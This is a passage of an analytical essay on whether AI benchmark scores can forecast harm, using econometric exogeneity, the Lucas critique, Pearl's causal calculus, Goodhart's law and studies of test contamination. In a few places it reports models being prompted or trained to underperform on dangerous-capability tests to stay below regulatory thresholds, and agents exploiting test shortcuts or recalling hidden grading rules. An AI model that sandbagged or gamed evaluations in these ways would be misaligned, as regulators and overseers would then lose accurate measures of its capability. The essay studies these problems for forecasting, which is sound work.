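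A large policy change can also alter one relation substantially and have little effect on another. Blanchard's *The Lucas Critique and the Volcker Deflation* examines the change in American monetary policy in October 1979. It finds little direct effect on the Phillips curve, which relates inflation to unemployment, until at least 1982, but a substantial effect on the relation between short-term and long-term interest rates.

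This record is some reason not to assume that every relation breaks down when policy changes. But it is weaker evidence of stability than it looks, because a test can miss a real change. Hendry and Santos cite a claim that earlier tests of super exogeneity were not good at detecting the failures Lucas described. The comparison with benchmarks is also imperfect, because developers have a reason to change scores directly, whereas the households in Lucas's example gain nothing by changing an economist's regression. A developer can gain customers with a higher score or avoid costly safeguards with a lower one.

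Lucas's remedy was to estimate how the parameters of behavior depend on policy, then forecast with the parameters that fit the new policy. For benchmarks, this would mean modeling how the slope depends on the way developers train. A model built this way can still be unstable. Federal Reserve economists Estrella and Fuhrer found that some models in which people look ahead may be less stable than models based only on the past, and that the models based only on the past also fitted the data better.

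### Pearl's objections

Pearl accepts that exogeneity is important but doubts that Engle, Hendry and Richard defined it. Before publishing a book on causality in 2000, Pearl asked many econometricians what we could conclude from knowing that a variable was super exogenous. Pearl also asked how we could tell whether a variable was super exogenous in a complete economic model with every parameter known to ten digits. Some replied that the 1983 article was ambiguous and that the concept no longer played any role. Others called the article one of the most important in econometrics but said that a proper answer would take volumes.

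Pearl argues that the definition depends on notation because it is stated in terms of joint distributions and their parameters, and a joint distribution does not show what causes what. The term "conditional model" is ambiguous for the same reason. It could mean the distribution of harm among AI models that happen to have a certain score, the distribution of harm after someone has set the score, or an equation for the mechanism that produces harm, and these contain different information. Pearl also finds it unclear what counts as a change in the marginal distribution, since this could be an outside intervention, a reorganization of the whole system or merely the arrival of new data.

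Pearl proposes to replace the definition with one equation:

$$P(y \mid do(x)) = P(y \mid x)$$

The left-hand side, marked by "do", is the probability of $y$ when someone intervenes to set $x$, while the right-hand side is the probability of $y$ among cases in which we observe $x$. A patient whose thermometer reads 39°C is probably ill, but the reading is not evidence of illness if the patient produced it by dipping the thermometer in hot tea. The probability of illness depends on whether the reading was observed or set, so the reading is not exogenous for illness by Pearl's criterion. Given a complete causal model, we can check the equation directly, which answers Pearl's second question.

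Pearl concedes that the idea that a conditional distribution can survive changes in the marginal process rests on "healthy intuition", and regards the equation above as the extreme case in which someone holds $x$ constant. Engle, Hendry and Richard could reply that their invariance condition concerns more than one joint distribution, because it compares the conditional model before and after an intervention. The analyst has to say which interventions count, and that choice requires causal knowledge that no joint distribution contains. The condition also need not depend on notation, since a probability of harm at each score that is the same before and after the intervention is the same however we write the parameters.

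They could add that fixing a variable at one value is only one kind of intervention, and often an unrealistic one. When governments change tax rules or central banks change how they respond to inflation, they alter the distribution of income or interest rates without fixing either at one value. An economist may only need to know that a relation will still hold after changes like these.

This reply works for super exogeneity but is less convincing for weak exogeneity, which is defined without reference to any class of interventions and can hold in a regression with no causal meaning. It also leaves a practical difficulty, because the condition does not help an analyst judge which interventions a relation will survive. Pearl (2014), in *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus*, complains that there is little point in estimating parameters if we must then use judgement to decide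 which of them are invariant. He wants economists to write their causal assumptions into the model, where others can inspect them, but economists would still have to judge which parameters are invariant.

### Setting a score and observing it

The two readings give different answers for benchmarks. Under Pearl's equation, a score of 70 is exogenous only if we would expect the same harm after setting the score to 70 as after observing a score of 70. Taken literally, setting a score means overwriting the number in a table of results, which would barely change the harm, apart from side effects such as attracting attackers to a model that looks powerful. But if we observe a score of 70, we learn that the AI model is probably capable. The equation therefore fails for practically any useful benchmark, because capability causes both the score and the harm.

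Under Engle, Hendry and Richard's definition, the score can still be super exogenous. If a benchmark measures capability perfectly and developers raise scores only by making AI models more capable, every model that scores 70 has the same capability, whether developers reached it with more computing power or better data. If developers also do not change safeguards or other influences on harm, the average harm at a score of 70 stays the same and the forecast remains valid. This is the more useful reading for a forecaster, who does not need the score to cause harm.

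Pearl's later paper offers a way to combine them. Pearl argues that if an action $I$ is meant to raise $x$ but also changes other things, we should compute $P(y \mid do(I))$, the result of the whole action, rather than $P(y \mid do(x))$. This is a reply to some critics who use Lucas to argue that an intervention may change the equation meant to predict its effect. Training is an action like $I$, because developers cannot set a score directly. They choose data, computing power and methods, which affect the score and everything else the AI model learns.

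A forecaster also sees the score that results. Adding it to Pearl's question gives a condition for forecasting harm from benchmarks:

$$P(H \mid S = s,\ do(I)) = P(H \mid S = s) \quad \text{for every } I \text{ in the stated class}$$

The right-hand side is the relation estimated from past AI models, and the left-hand side is the harm done by models that reach the same score after developers have changed their training in the way $I$ describes. The equation is the invariance part of super exogeneity in Pearl's notation, which makes the intervention explicit. Neither Pearl nor the three econometricians wrote it for benchmarks.

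Whether a score reached by new training indicates the same ability as an equal score in the past depends on the training. A score of 70 means what it did before if the developer uses more computing power and the AI model improves on the test and at real tasks in the old proportion. It indicates less ability at real tasks if the developer drills the model on the test's own questions. Most training probably falls between these cases, since practice on hacking puzzles, for example, may teach some real hacking as well as tricks that work only on puzzles. Pearl holds that whoever asks the question is responsible for specifying the intervention. Outside forecasters often can't do this because they see the score but not the training behind it.

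## What does training for a benchmark do to the link between score and harm?

Two equations are enough to work out how different kinds of training change a forecast. They are an illustration with invented numbers, and nobody has estimated them for real benchmarks:

$$S = C + G + e$$

$$H = \beta C + u$$

A score is the sum of capability, $C$, benchmark-specific gain, $G$, and noise, $e$, such as luck with the particular questions. Harm depends on capability and on other influences, $u$, such as how well potential victims defend themselves. The parameter of interest is $\beta$, the harm each unit of capability adds. $C$, $G$, $e$ and $u$ are independent of each other and normally distributed, and $e$ and $u$ have a mean of zero. Scores and harm are measured relative to the average of the older AI models, so a harm of 0 means average harm rather than none.

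The first equation resembles the one in *The Benchmark Ceiling* and has some support in other work. *AI Cartography* (2026) compares statistical models of results on several benchmarks and finds that the best ones have a single general factor plus a component specific to each benchmark. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that estimates of general capability are cleaner when the statistical model has a separate error term for each benchmark. The second equation has much less support because there is so little data on harm.

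### The slope depends on how scores arise

Capability is the only term that appears in both equations, so the covariance of score and harm is $\beta\,\mathrm{Var}(C)$. Dividing by the variance of the scores gives the slope of the regression line:

$$b = \beta\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(C)}{\mathrm{Var}(C) + \mathrm{Var}(G) + \mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

The fraction is the share of the variance in scores that comes from capability. It has the same form as the slope for Lucas's households, with capability in place of permanent income. Only $\beta$ describes how harm arises, while the three variances describe how scores arise.

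Suppose $\beta$ is 2. Among the older AI models, capability has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, noise has a variance of 0.25, and nobody has trained for the benchmark, so $G$ is 0. The slope is then 2 × 1/1.25, or 1.6, and the regression line predicts a harm of 3.2 for a model that scores 2. This is less than $\beta$ times the score, or 4, because noise has probably raised such a high score, and the model's expected capability is 1.6. The slope already includes this discount, so the forecasts are right on average as long as scores keep arising in the same way.

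For other averages, the line follows from the fact that a regression line passes through the mean score and the mean harm. If capability has mean $\mu_C$ and benchmark-specific gain has mean $\mu_G$, expected harm at a given score is

$$E[H \mid S] = (\beta - b)\mu_C - b\mu_G + bS$$

The first two terms form the intercept, which is 0 for the older models.

### Four ways to reach a score of 2

The table shows the correct line for a new generation of AI models after each of four changes in training. The forecaster does not know about the change and still predicts 3.2 for a model that scores 2.

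| Change in the new AI models | Intercept | Slope | Expected harm at a score of 2 | Old forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.6 | 3.2 | correct |
| Training for the benchmark adds a gain with mean 1 and variance 0.5 | −1.14 | 1.14 | 1.14 | 2.06 too high |
| Mean capability rises to 2 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 4.0 | 0.8 too low |
| Developers hold every score down by 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 4.8 | 1.6 too low |
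| Training adds an untested harmful skill worth 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 4.7 | 1.5 too low |

Training for the benchmark changes both the slope and the intercept. The variance of the scores rises from 1.25 to 1.75, which lowers the slope to 2/1.75, or 1.14. The mean score rises to 1, so a model that scores 2 is only one unit above average. If every model had gained 1 point, the slope would have stayed at 1.6 and the expected harm for that model would have been 1.6. A forecaster who knew about such a uniform gain could subtract it from each score and forecast as accurately as before. Unequal gains cannot be corrected this way, because the forecaster cannot tell which models gained most. They also make forecasts less precise. The variance in harm that comes from not knowing a model's capability rises from 0.8 to 1.71, so error margins based on the older models would be too narrow.

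Whether $C$ and $G$ are independent matters little in this example. The slope would be 1.11 if more capable models also had larger gains, with a covariance of 0.25, and 1.20 if the covariance were −0.25.

When mean capability rises, the old forecast is too low, even though no developer has gamed the benchmark. Among the older models, a score of 2 was exceptional and usually due in part to good luck, so the old line adjusts that score downward. Among the new models, 2 is the average score, so good and bad luck cancel out and expected capability is 2.

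This is the Lucas critique in the form that Hendry and Santos give it. In their equation, people respond to the expected value of a variable, but the economist uses the value that actually occurs. Without its terms for past values, the equation is

$$E[y \mid z] = \mu + (\beta - \gamma)\mu_z + \gamma z$$

Here $\beta$ is the effect of the expected value, $\gamma$ is the regression slope and $\mu_z$ is the mean of $z$. To apply this to benchmarks, let $y$ be harm and $z$ the score, and replace expectations with hidden capability. With $\mu = 0$, the intercept shifts by $(\beta - \gamma)\mu_z$, which is (2 − 1.6) × 2, or 0.8. Scores were never weakly exogenous for $\beta$, since the regression estimated 1.6 instead of 2. But while mean capability was 0, the product was also 0, so this flaw did not affect the forecasts until there was a location shift, a lasting change in an average.

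The size of this error depends on how noisy the scores are relative to the variation in capability. If capability had varied more among the older models, with a variance of 9, the slope would have been 1.95 and the same rise in mean capability would have shifted the intercept by only 0.11. Real data sets often cover several generations of models with very different capabilities, so this error may be small in practice. It will be larger for a forecaster who has uplift results for only a few similar models.

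A forecaster could also correct for the rising average. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds a price index for AI services, adjusts each uncertain capability estimate toward the mean of the models that entered the market in the same month. In the example, adjusting toward the new mean of 2 instead of the old mean of 0 would give the correct forecast of 4. But this works only if the forecaster knows why scores have risen. Suppose the mean rose by 2 because training for the benchmark added 2 points to every model's score. Expected harm at a score of 2 would then be 0 instead of 4, but the scores would have the same mean and variance as after a real rise in capability, so data on scores alone could not distinguish the two cases.

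If developers hold every score down by 1, a model that scores 2 would otherwise have scored 3, so its expected harm is 1.6 × 3, or 4.8. The score is as informative as before, but a forecaster who doesn't add the 1 back will predict 1.6 × 2, or 3.2.

A skill that the benchmark doesn't test changes the harm equation but not the scores. A developer might train a model to work unsupervised for days, while the benchmark contains only short tasks. The old slope would already include this skill if older models had it in proportion to their capability. The forecast fails because training added the skill separately. *AI Cartography* shows that if a general factor and more specific factors together explain benchmark results, two models can have identical scores on every benchmark and still differ in their underlying abilities.

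### When the old line still works

If there is no noise and no benchmark-specific gain, the slope is $\beta$ and the intercept is 0, whatever the mean and variance of capability. The old line therefore still holds after any change in capability, as in the earlier case of a benchmark that measures capability perfectly.

The old line can also stay accurate because two changes cancel. Suppose mean capability rises by 2, which adds 0.8 to the intercept, and training for the benchmark adds 0.5 to every score, which subtracts 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8 from the intercept. The old line is then still correct at every score. A forecaster who saw this accuracy might conclude that nobody had trained for the benchmark. If the next generation became more capable but training for the benchmark raised scores no further, the forecasts would be too low.

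### How developers raise and lower scores

How much developers train for a benchmark depends partly on what others do with the scores. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study this feedback in what may be the closest published model to the one above. People or firms produce data, such as test results or the text of a website, and a decision-maker uses the data to reward them. What the decision-maker observes is

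$$x = \eta + m w \gamma$$

where $\eta$ is the natural level, $\gamma$ is the ability to game, $m$ measures how easy the data are to manipulate, and $w$ is the weight that the decision-maker gives to the data. In the terms used here, $\eta$ corresponds to capability and $mw\gamma$ to benchmark-specific gain.

Frankel and Kartik give an example where $m$ and both variances are 1 and gaming ability is unrelated to the natural level. Before anyone uses the data for decisions, a regression of $\eta$ on $x$ has a slope of 1. If the decision-maker then sets $w$ to 1, gaming begins and the slope falls to 0.5. If the decision-maker keeps re-estimating the slope and using it as the new weight, the weight settles at about 0.68, where the two are equal. Decisions would be more accurate with a lower weight of about 0.59, because giving the data less weight also reduces gaming. By the same logic, a forecast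 of harm that triggers safeguards could affect the scores it depends on.

Putting test questions in the training data is the clearest way to raise $G$ without raising $C$. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained small language models on nine sets of tasks from a public benchmark and left out another set. The T5 models, one of the families tested, did well on those nine sets and much worse on the one left out. An AI agent that finds the answers during the test has the same effect on a forecast. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) compares scores with and without such shortcuts in five cases and finds that the shortcuts added between 0.447 and 1.00 to the score. The researchers had already confirmed a shortcut in each case, so the results do not show how large the gain is on a typical task.

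Training on tasks that merely resemble the test is harder to classify. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this "training on the test task" and do not consider it malpractice. It includes adding question-and-answer data to a model's early training, or choosing training data by how much they improve benchmark results. The researchers compared 56 language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and GSM8K, a set of math word problems. With the same computing power, models trained after November 2023 scored about 7 percentage points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older ones. The difference almost disappeared when the researchers gave all the models the same additional training on similar tasks.

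Another of their experiments suggests that the newer models had not simply memorised questions. The newer models at first had no apparent advantage on two other benchmarks, but an advantage appeared after the researchers rewrote the questions in the multiple-choice style of MMLU. Skill with multiple-choice questions is of little use to an attacker, so it belongs to $G$ in a forecast of harm. Skill at solving mathematical problems may belong partly to $C$, depending on the harm.

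Equal extra training makes $G$ more similar across models but does not remove it. A uniform gain leaves the slope intact but makes the old intercept wrong, so a forecaster would have to give the older models the same training and refit the line to their new scores.

Schools had this problem long before AI developers did. *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability* (Koretz, 2015) describes how teachers respond to pressure to raise scores. Some teach more or better, which produces real gains, and a few cheat. Others coach pupils in incidental features of the test. One preparation book advised pupils to memorise common side lengths of right-angled triangles, such as 3, 4 and 5, so they could answer questions on Pythagoras's theorem without understanding it. Teachers may also shift time from untested parts of a subject to tested ones, which Koretz calls reallocation.

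Reallocation can inflate a score even if pupils have mastered everything they answer correctly. Suppose an attack depends equally on finding security flaws and avoiding detection, but a benchmark tests only the first. If training adds one unit of skill at finding flaws, the score rises by one unit but capability for the attack rises by only half a unit. The other half of the score increase is benchmark-specific gain, even though the model has acquired the skill that the benchmark tests.

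Selective reporting changes the noise in the published score. Suppose a developer runs the benchmark twice, with noise that differs between the runs, and publishes the better result. In the example, this raises the average published score by 0.28 and lowers the variance of the noise from 0.25 to 0.17. The correct forecast at a score of 2 falls from 3.2 to about 2.9. Publishing the best of many runs, or the most favorable of several benchmarks, would have a larger effect.

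Broad training, such as training with more computing power or better programming data, mainly raises $C$. The forecaster then risks underpredicting harm, because the older scores are noisy or because the benchmark does not test the model's new skills.

Developers can also lower scores on purpose. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews an experiment in which researchers prompted leading AI models to do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities while maintaining their results on harmless ones. The researchers could also train models to reach a chosen score. Suppose developers use such training to stay below a regulatory threshold, so that every model that would have scored above 2 scores exactly 2. Expected harm among these models is then about 3.9 instead of 3.2, while forecasts for lower scores remain correct.

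### What Goodhart's law leaves open

People often sum up these problems as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, he observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Monetary policy offers some evidence for the law. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, from the Reserve Bank of Australia, describes a comparison of several developed economies by the economist Andersen. In each country, the money supply measure that the authorities targeted related to the economy differently from the measures they did not target.

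The law does not indicate which way a forecast will err or by how much. In the score model, an unequal benchmark-specific gain lowers the slope and makes forecasts at high scores too high. Holding all scores down does not change the slope but makes forecasts too low. A score that developers target can remain a good measure if they raise it only by improving capability. A forecast can also fail when nobody targets the measure, for example when average capability rises and scores are noisy. Exogeneity analysis distinguishes these cases by identifying which parameters of the conditional model change when training does.

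Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, offer more detail than the law itself. They describe four mechanisms:

- In the regressional form, selecting for a high score also selects for luck. *Embedded Agency* (2019) considers this the easiest form to overcome, because one can simply use Bayes' rule. The regression line does so when it predicts 3.2 instead of 4, though its correction is right only while the averages and variances stay the same.
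- In the extremal form, the relation changes outside the range of the data. A line fitted to weak AI models may not hold for much stronger ones, even with no noise and no gaming.
- In the causal form, someone intervenes and changes the relation. Manheim and Garrabrant include interventions on a common cause of the measure and the goal, which for benchmarks is capability. If developers' models became more alike and the variance of capability fell to 0.25, the slope would fall from 1.6 to 1, because noise would account for half of the variation in scores.
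- In the adversarial form, someone with different goals exploits the measure, as a developer does by tuning a model to stay below a threshold.

Research on Goodhart's law also shows a limit of the linear model. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that the law's effect is very weak if the gap between measure and goal is normally distributed. If very large gaps are common enough, the correlation between measure and goal becomes negative among the highest values of the measure. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) therefore recommends looking at how the goal changes as the measure rises, as well as at the correlation.

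A few cases of extreme training for a benchmark could make the highest score a sign of memorisation rather than danger. Suppose one AI model in a hundred has memorised the answers, which adds 5 points to its score, and the others have no benchmark-specific gain. Almost none of the models that score 2 have memorised the answers, so their expected harm is still about 3.2. Models that have not memorised the answers almost never score 5, so nearly every model with that score has memorised them, and its expected harm is close to 0 rather than the 8 that the old line predicts.

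### Keeping test data independent of the model

Validity theory, from psychological and educational testing, sets out what must be true before we can draw a particular conclusion from a score. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) applies it to machine learning. The paper starts with the most modest conclusion, that a model would do as well on new questions of the same kind. We can draw this conclusion if the test data are independent of the model, the questions are independent random samples from one distribution, and there are enough questions.

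Training on the test questions violates the first condition. Years of research on the same benchmark can also violate it, even if no question enters the training data, because researchers keep the methods that did well on the benchmark. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that such dependence does not always invalidate the conclusion, but may mean that a reliable estimate needs many more questions.

When researchers rebuilt ImageNet, a well-known test of image recognition, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images, but their ranking stayed the same. The researchers attributed the drop to slight differences in how they had collected the images, because newer models showed a smaller drop, and overuse of the old test should not have made the drop smaller. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which model is better more firmly than claims about how good a model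 is. Rankings are not enough to forecast harm. If training for the benchmark raises every score by 1, the ranking is unchanged, but the forecast is 1.6 too high.

Scores are noisier when a benchmark has fewer questions. For a model that solves about half the questions, the standard error from sampling them is roughly 8 percentage points with 40 questions and 2.5 with 400. Noise can also grow as a benchmark ages. In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, questions add less to a benchmark's validity if they are too easy for the best models or if developers have seen them, and the variance of the noise is inversely proportional to the square of validity. If validity halved in the example, the variance of the noise would rise from 0.25 to 1, the slope would fall to 1, and expected harm at a score of 2 would fall from 3.2 to 2.

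*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) proposes reporting how credible each score is alongside the score. It argues that a model with a slightly lower score may deserve more trust if its result depends less on familiarity with the benchmark. Reporting credibility would be most useful for forecasting if it included an estimate of each model's benchmark-specific gain, which the forecaster could subtract from the score.

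Independent test data and many questions would bring the score close to what the benchmark is able to measure. The forecaster can equate that with capability only if the tasks also represent the ability in question, a condition Freiesleben and Zezulka call conceptualization. A hacking test that leaves out avoiding detection fails this condition however many new questions it has. All of these conditions concern only the step from score to capability, not the step from capability to harm.

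## Have scores on targeted benchmarks risen faster than scores on fresh tests?

Nobody can observe benchmark-specific gain directly. But if developers train for a benchmark, their AI models should do better on it than on an equally hard test the developers have not trained for. Such a test is difficult to find or make. Researchers have tried several approaches, and their results range from no clear gap to models that reproduce whole test sets from memory.

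### A new copy of an old test

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Hugh Zhang and colleagues compared models' scores on GSM8K, a benchmark of math word problems, with their scores on new problems of matched difficulty. They had people write about 1,200 of these problems, called GSM1k, and kept them private. Some families of models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's own text tended to have larger drops, which suggests partial memorisation. The strongest models of the time showed little or no drop.

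GSM1k can detect only gains specific to GSM8K's own problems, because the new problems were written to resemble the old ones. A model trained on thousands of school maths problems will do well on both sets, so it could pass the GSM1k check even if much of its score came from that training. In experiments by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, such training accounted for nearly all of the newer models' lead on GSM8K.

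### Benchmarks that developers report

A later study uses many benchmarks at once. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at the research organisation Epoch AI and at Google DeepMind, places AI models and benchmarks on a single scale:

$$\text{score}(m, b) = \sigma(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b))$$

Here $C_m$ is the estimated capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, so a model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals the model's capability. The capability estimate comes entirely from scores, so it can include benchmark-specific gain.

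The researchers looked for such gain by estimating each model's capability twice. The first estimate used benchmarks they call "optimized-for", on which at least one of eight large developers had publicly reported a score. The second used benchmarks on which none of the eight had reported a score. Unreported benchmarks tend to be newer and harder, so the comparison covers only benchmarks created in 2024 or later, nine of them reported and ten unreported.

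The two estimates are not directly comparable, because the scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 1 to every capability and every difficulty, for example, would leave all the predicted scores unchanged. The researchers therefore chose one benchmark as an anchor, fixed its difficulty at 0 and its slope at 1, and included it in both sets. This puts the anchor on the wrong side of one comparison, so they repeated the procedure with different anchors from both sets and averaged the results. (The paper counts 19 benchmarks but 20 anchors.)

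On average, models looked 0.12 units more capable on the reported benchmarks. The paper calls this a sixth of a year's progress, but at its main estimate of 0.55 units a year it is about a fifth, or two and a half months. A sixth would fit the faster rate that the paper finds since April 2024. Whether that gap is small depends on the use. When the paper converts capability into the length of tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take people, 0.12 units corresponds to tasks that are about 56% longer.

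The gap could be a coincidence, since any two sets of benchmarks will give somewhat different estimates. The researchers checked this with a permutation test. For each anchor, they randomly split the other benchmarks into two equal sets 100 times, ignoring who had reported what, and measured the gap between the two estimates each time. The p-value, which is the share of random splits with a gap at least as large as the real one, ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 depending on the anchor and averaged 0.22, so the gap is not statistically significant.

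Developers may still have gained from training for the benchmarks, because the test could have missed the gain. By a rough calculation, if the gaps from random splits follow a bell curve around zero, a p-value of 0.22 for a gap of 0.12 means that a gap would have had to reach about 0.19 to 0.26 to be significant. The test would miss a true gap of that size, equal to four to six months of progress, about half the time. The results for different anchors add little certainty because they reuse the same benchmarks.

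The definition of "optimized-for" is also crude, because a benchmark qualifies with one published score, whether or not anyone trained for it. The category therefore includes the private problems of FrontierMath, a research-level mathematics benchmark, and LiveBench, which was designed to limit leaks. It also includes Cybench, a hacking test on which a developer may prefer a low score. Some training for reported coding benchmarks probably also helps on unreported ones. All of this would make a real gap look smaller. The choice of models would have the same effect, because the researchers avoided models that developers had heavily optimized for a particular benchmark. That is sensible for measuring general progress, but it excludes the most likely cases of gaming.

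A gap could also arise without any gaming, because developers may work harder on mathematics and programming than on the skills the unreported benchmarks test, which include computer games, creative writing and guessing locations from photographs. The same data contain signs of specialisation. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark, but several did worse than predicted on the photograph test, where Google's Gemini models did better. If the extra coding skill is real and useful to attackers, a forecaster should count it as capability.

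### Tests with a known release date

A test that appears on a known date offers a different comparison, because models released earlier cannot have trained on its questions. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, use AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for American school students from February 2025. They predict each model's score on it from the model's score on MATH-500, an older set of competition problems:

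$$\text{logit}(y_i) = \alpha + \beta\,\text{logit}(m_i) + \gamma P_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $y_i$ is the share of AIME questions that model $i$ answers correctly, and $m_i$ is the share for MATH-500. The logit is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. It is 0 for a score of 50% and about 1.4 for 80%. $P_i$ is 1 if model $i$ came out after the competition and 0 otherwise. If developers trained on the AIME questions, the later models should do better on AIME than their MATH-500 scores predict, and $\gamma$ should be positive.

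For 90 models, the estimate of $\gamma$ was positive but not significant (p = 0.15). Zhang, Jin and colleagues found no clear evidence of inflated AIME scores but could not rule out a modest effect. One difficulty is that every model in the comparison came out after MATH-500. If developers trained the later models more heavily on MATH-500, the regression would predict AIME scores that were too high for those models and could hide a gain there. On the other hand, new training methods that help most with hard problems would make $\gamma$ positive even if no model had seen the questions. Also, a model released a few weeks after the competition counts as a later model, although its developer had hardly any time to train on the questions.

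The same paper also checks open-weight models, which anyone can download, more broadly. For six benchmarks, it estimates the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at a given amount of computing power, then compares that limit with the scores of models released over the next three months. If developers were increasingly training for a benchmark, more than 2% of the newer models should exceed the limit. On four of the benchmarks, the share that did was within 2 percentage points of the expected share. On difficult mathematics problems, newer models exceeded the limit more often. Either better mathematical training or more practice for the test would explain this. The four stable results cover only mid-2024 to March 2025, so they are little evidence about earlier gains.

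Turkel, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *OpenGameEval*, compared tasks with and without public solutions. In their benchmark, AI models program parts of Roblox games. It has 46 main tasks from October 2025, whose solutions they withheld, and 38 from April 2026, whose solutions they published. The two groups differ in difficulty, so a model's scores on them cannot be compared directly, and the researchers measured how the gap in scores between the groups changed from older to newer models by the same developer.

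Newer Claude models gained 0.7 points more on the withheld tasks than on the tasks with public solutions, and newer GPT models gained 2.9 more. Newer models gained 1.6 points less on the withheld tasks for GLM, a Chinese family of models, and 5.8 less for Gemini. The average difference is −1.0, with a 95% interval from −6.9 to 5.0. Training on the public solutions would produce a negative difference, but with only four families the interval is compatible with almost anything from a substantial gain from such training to none. An effect is unlikely because the solutions became public in April 2026 at the earliest and the researchers tested the models between May and July, so developers of most of these models had little or no opportunity to use them. Leaks from the October tasks, whose instructions had been public for longer, would make the difference more positive. The comparison would not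 detect training on the tasks that helped an older and a newer model equally.

### Coding tests under pressure

Programming benchmarks suit this question better because developers openly compete on them. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from real software projects, became standard in announcements of new models after OpenAI published it in August 2024. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) called it "increasingly contaminated" and recommended another test. The company blamed both flawed grading and leaks into training data, and discussed leaks for its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The problem extended beyond marketing, because OpenAI also tracks and forecasts this kind of ability under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting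 AI Coding Leaderboards*, calls the withdrawal the most visible instance of a problem that researchers had pointed out for years.

Flawed grading and training on the test both inflate scores, but they are different problems. *SWE-ABS* (2026) introduced stricter checks for half of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and the success rates of the five best agents (AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps) fell by an average of 14.6 percentage points. Those agents had received credit for faulty solutions. Even a model that was not trained on the test can receive such credit.

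Scores on new versions of a benchmark are similarly hard to interpret. In *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), Cognition, which sells a coding agent, gives results for the same models on the old and new versions of its coding test. Scores fell from 54.6% to 45.5% for Claude Opus 5.5, from 53.3% to 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra, from 47.6% to 28.6% for Grok 4.7, and from 47.5% to 26.3% for Gemini 4 Argon. The unequal drops might mean that some developers had trained more for the old version. But Cognition made the new tasks harder on purpose. Their reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average, and weaker models may cope less well with larger tasks.

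Changing familiar tasks slightly is more informative. In October 2026 Gavin Lo and Justin Lo published MaxxBench, which takes 89 tasks from the coding benchmark DeepSWE and alters their requirements or starting code. A new version might require file names in lowercase. The reference solutions and automatic checks change to match. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) report in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* that the changes sharply reduced many agents' scores. They repeated the experiment with two Chinese models. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%.

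Drops of 13 and 16 points are larger than most of those on GSM1k. Some of the difference may come from the altered tasks being harder, since an unusual requirement gives a model one more thing to get wrong. Testing programmers who had seen neither version could show how much harder the altered tasks are, but the replication did not include this test.

### Recall of hidden tests

Qin and colleagues distinguish "benchmaxxing", which is training for a benchmark without using its test examples, from "benchleaking", in which the test examples enter the training data. Both can produce benchmark-specific gain. Benchleaking is easier to demonstrate, because a model may reveal details that it could only have learned from the test.

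Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker looked for such details in a report from November 2026. They used Terminal-Bench, where an agent completes tasks by typing commands and hidden checks grade the result. In 23% of its attempts, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated rules that appear only in the hidden checks as if they were part of its instructions. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. When the researchers edited a task to contradict one of these rules, the newer model still followed the old rule, which is hard to explain as a good guess about what a grader would want.

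Qin and colleagues repeated this study as well, with one attempt per task. While solving tasks normally, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated apparent hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for Kimi K3. When the researchers prompted the models to list their instructions, the counts were 34 and 6 out of 66. One task is to write a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale. The task gives no vocal ranges, yet Kimi K3.1 Pro listed all four ranges used in the hidden check. An automatic judge did the counting, and some rules may be guessable, since choir voice ranges, for instance, are fairly conventional. But guessing should affect both models, so it does not easily explain the difference.

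These counts do not show how much recalling the rules raised the score. If Kimi K3.1 Pro had solved all nine tasks only because it recalled the rules, its score on the 63 tasks would be 14 points too high, but it would probably have solved some of them anyway. On the other hand, a model can use a rule without stating it, which the judge would miss.

For forecasting, the comparison between the two versions matters more than the exact size of the effect. Vaccaro and colleagues proposed forecasting uplift from scores alone, but only for minor versions of a model. Kimi K3.1 is numbered as a minor version of Kimi K3, but recall of the test seems to have contributed much more to its score than to Kimi K3's.

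### Test sets in training data

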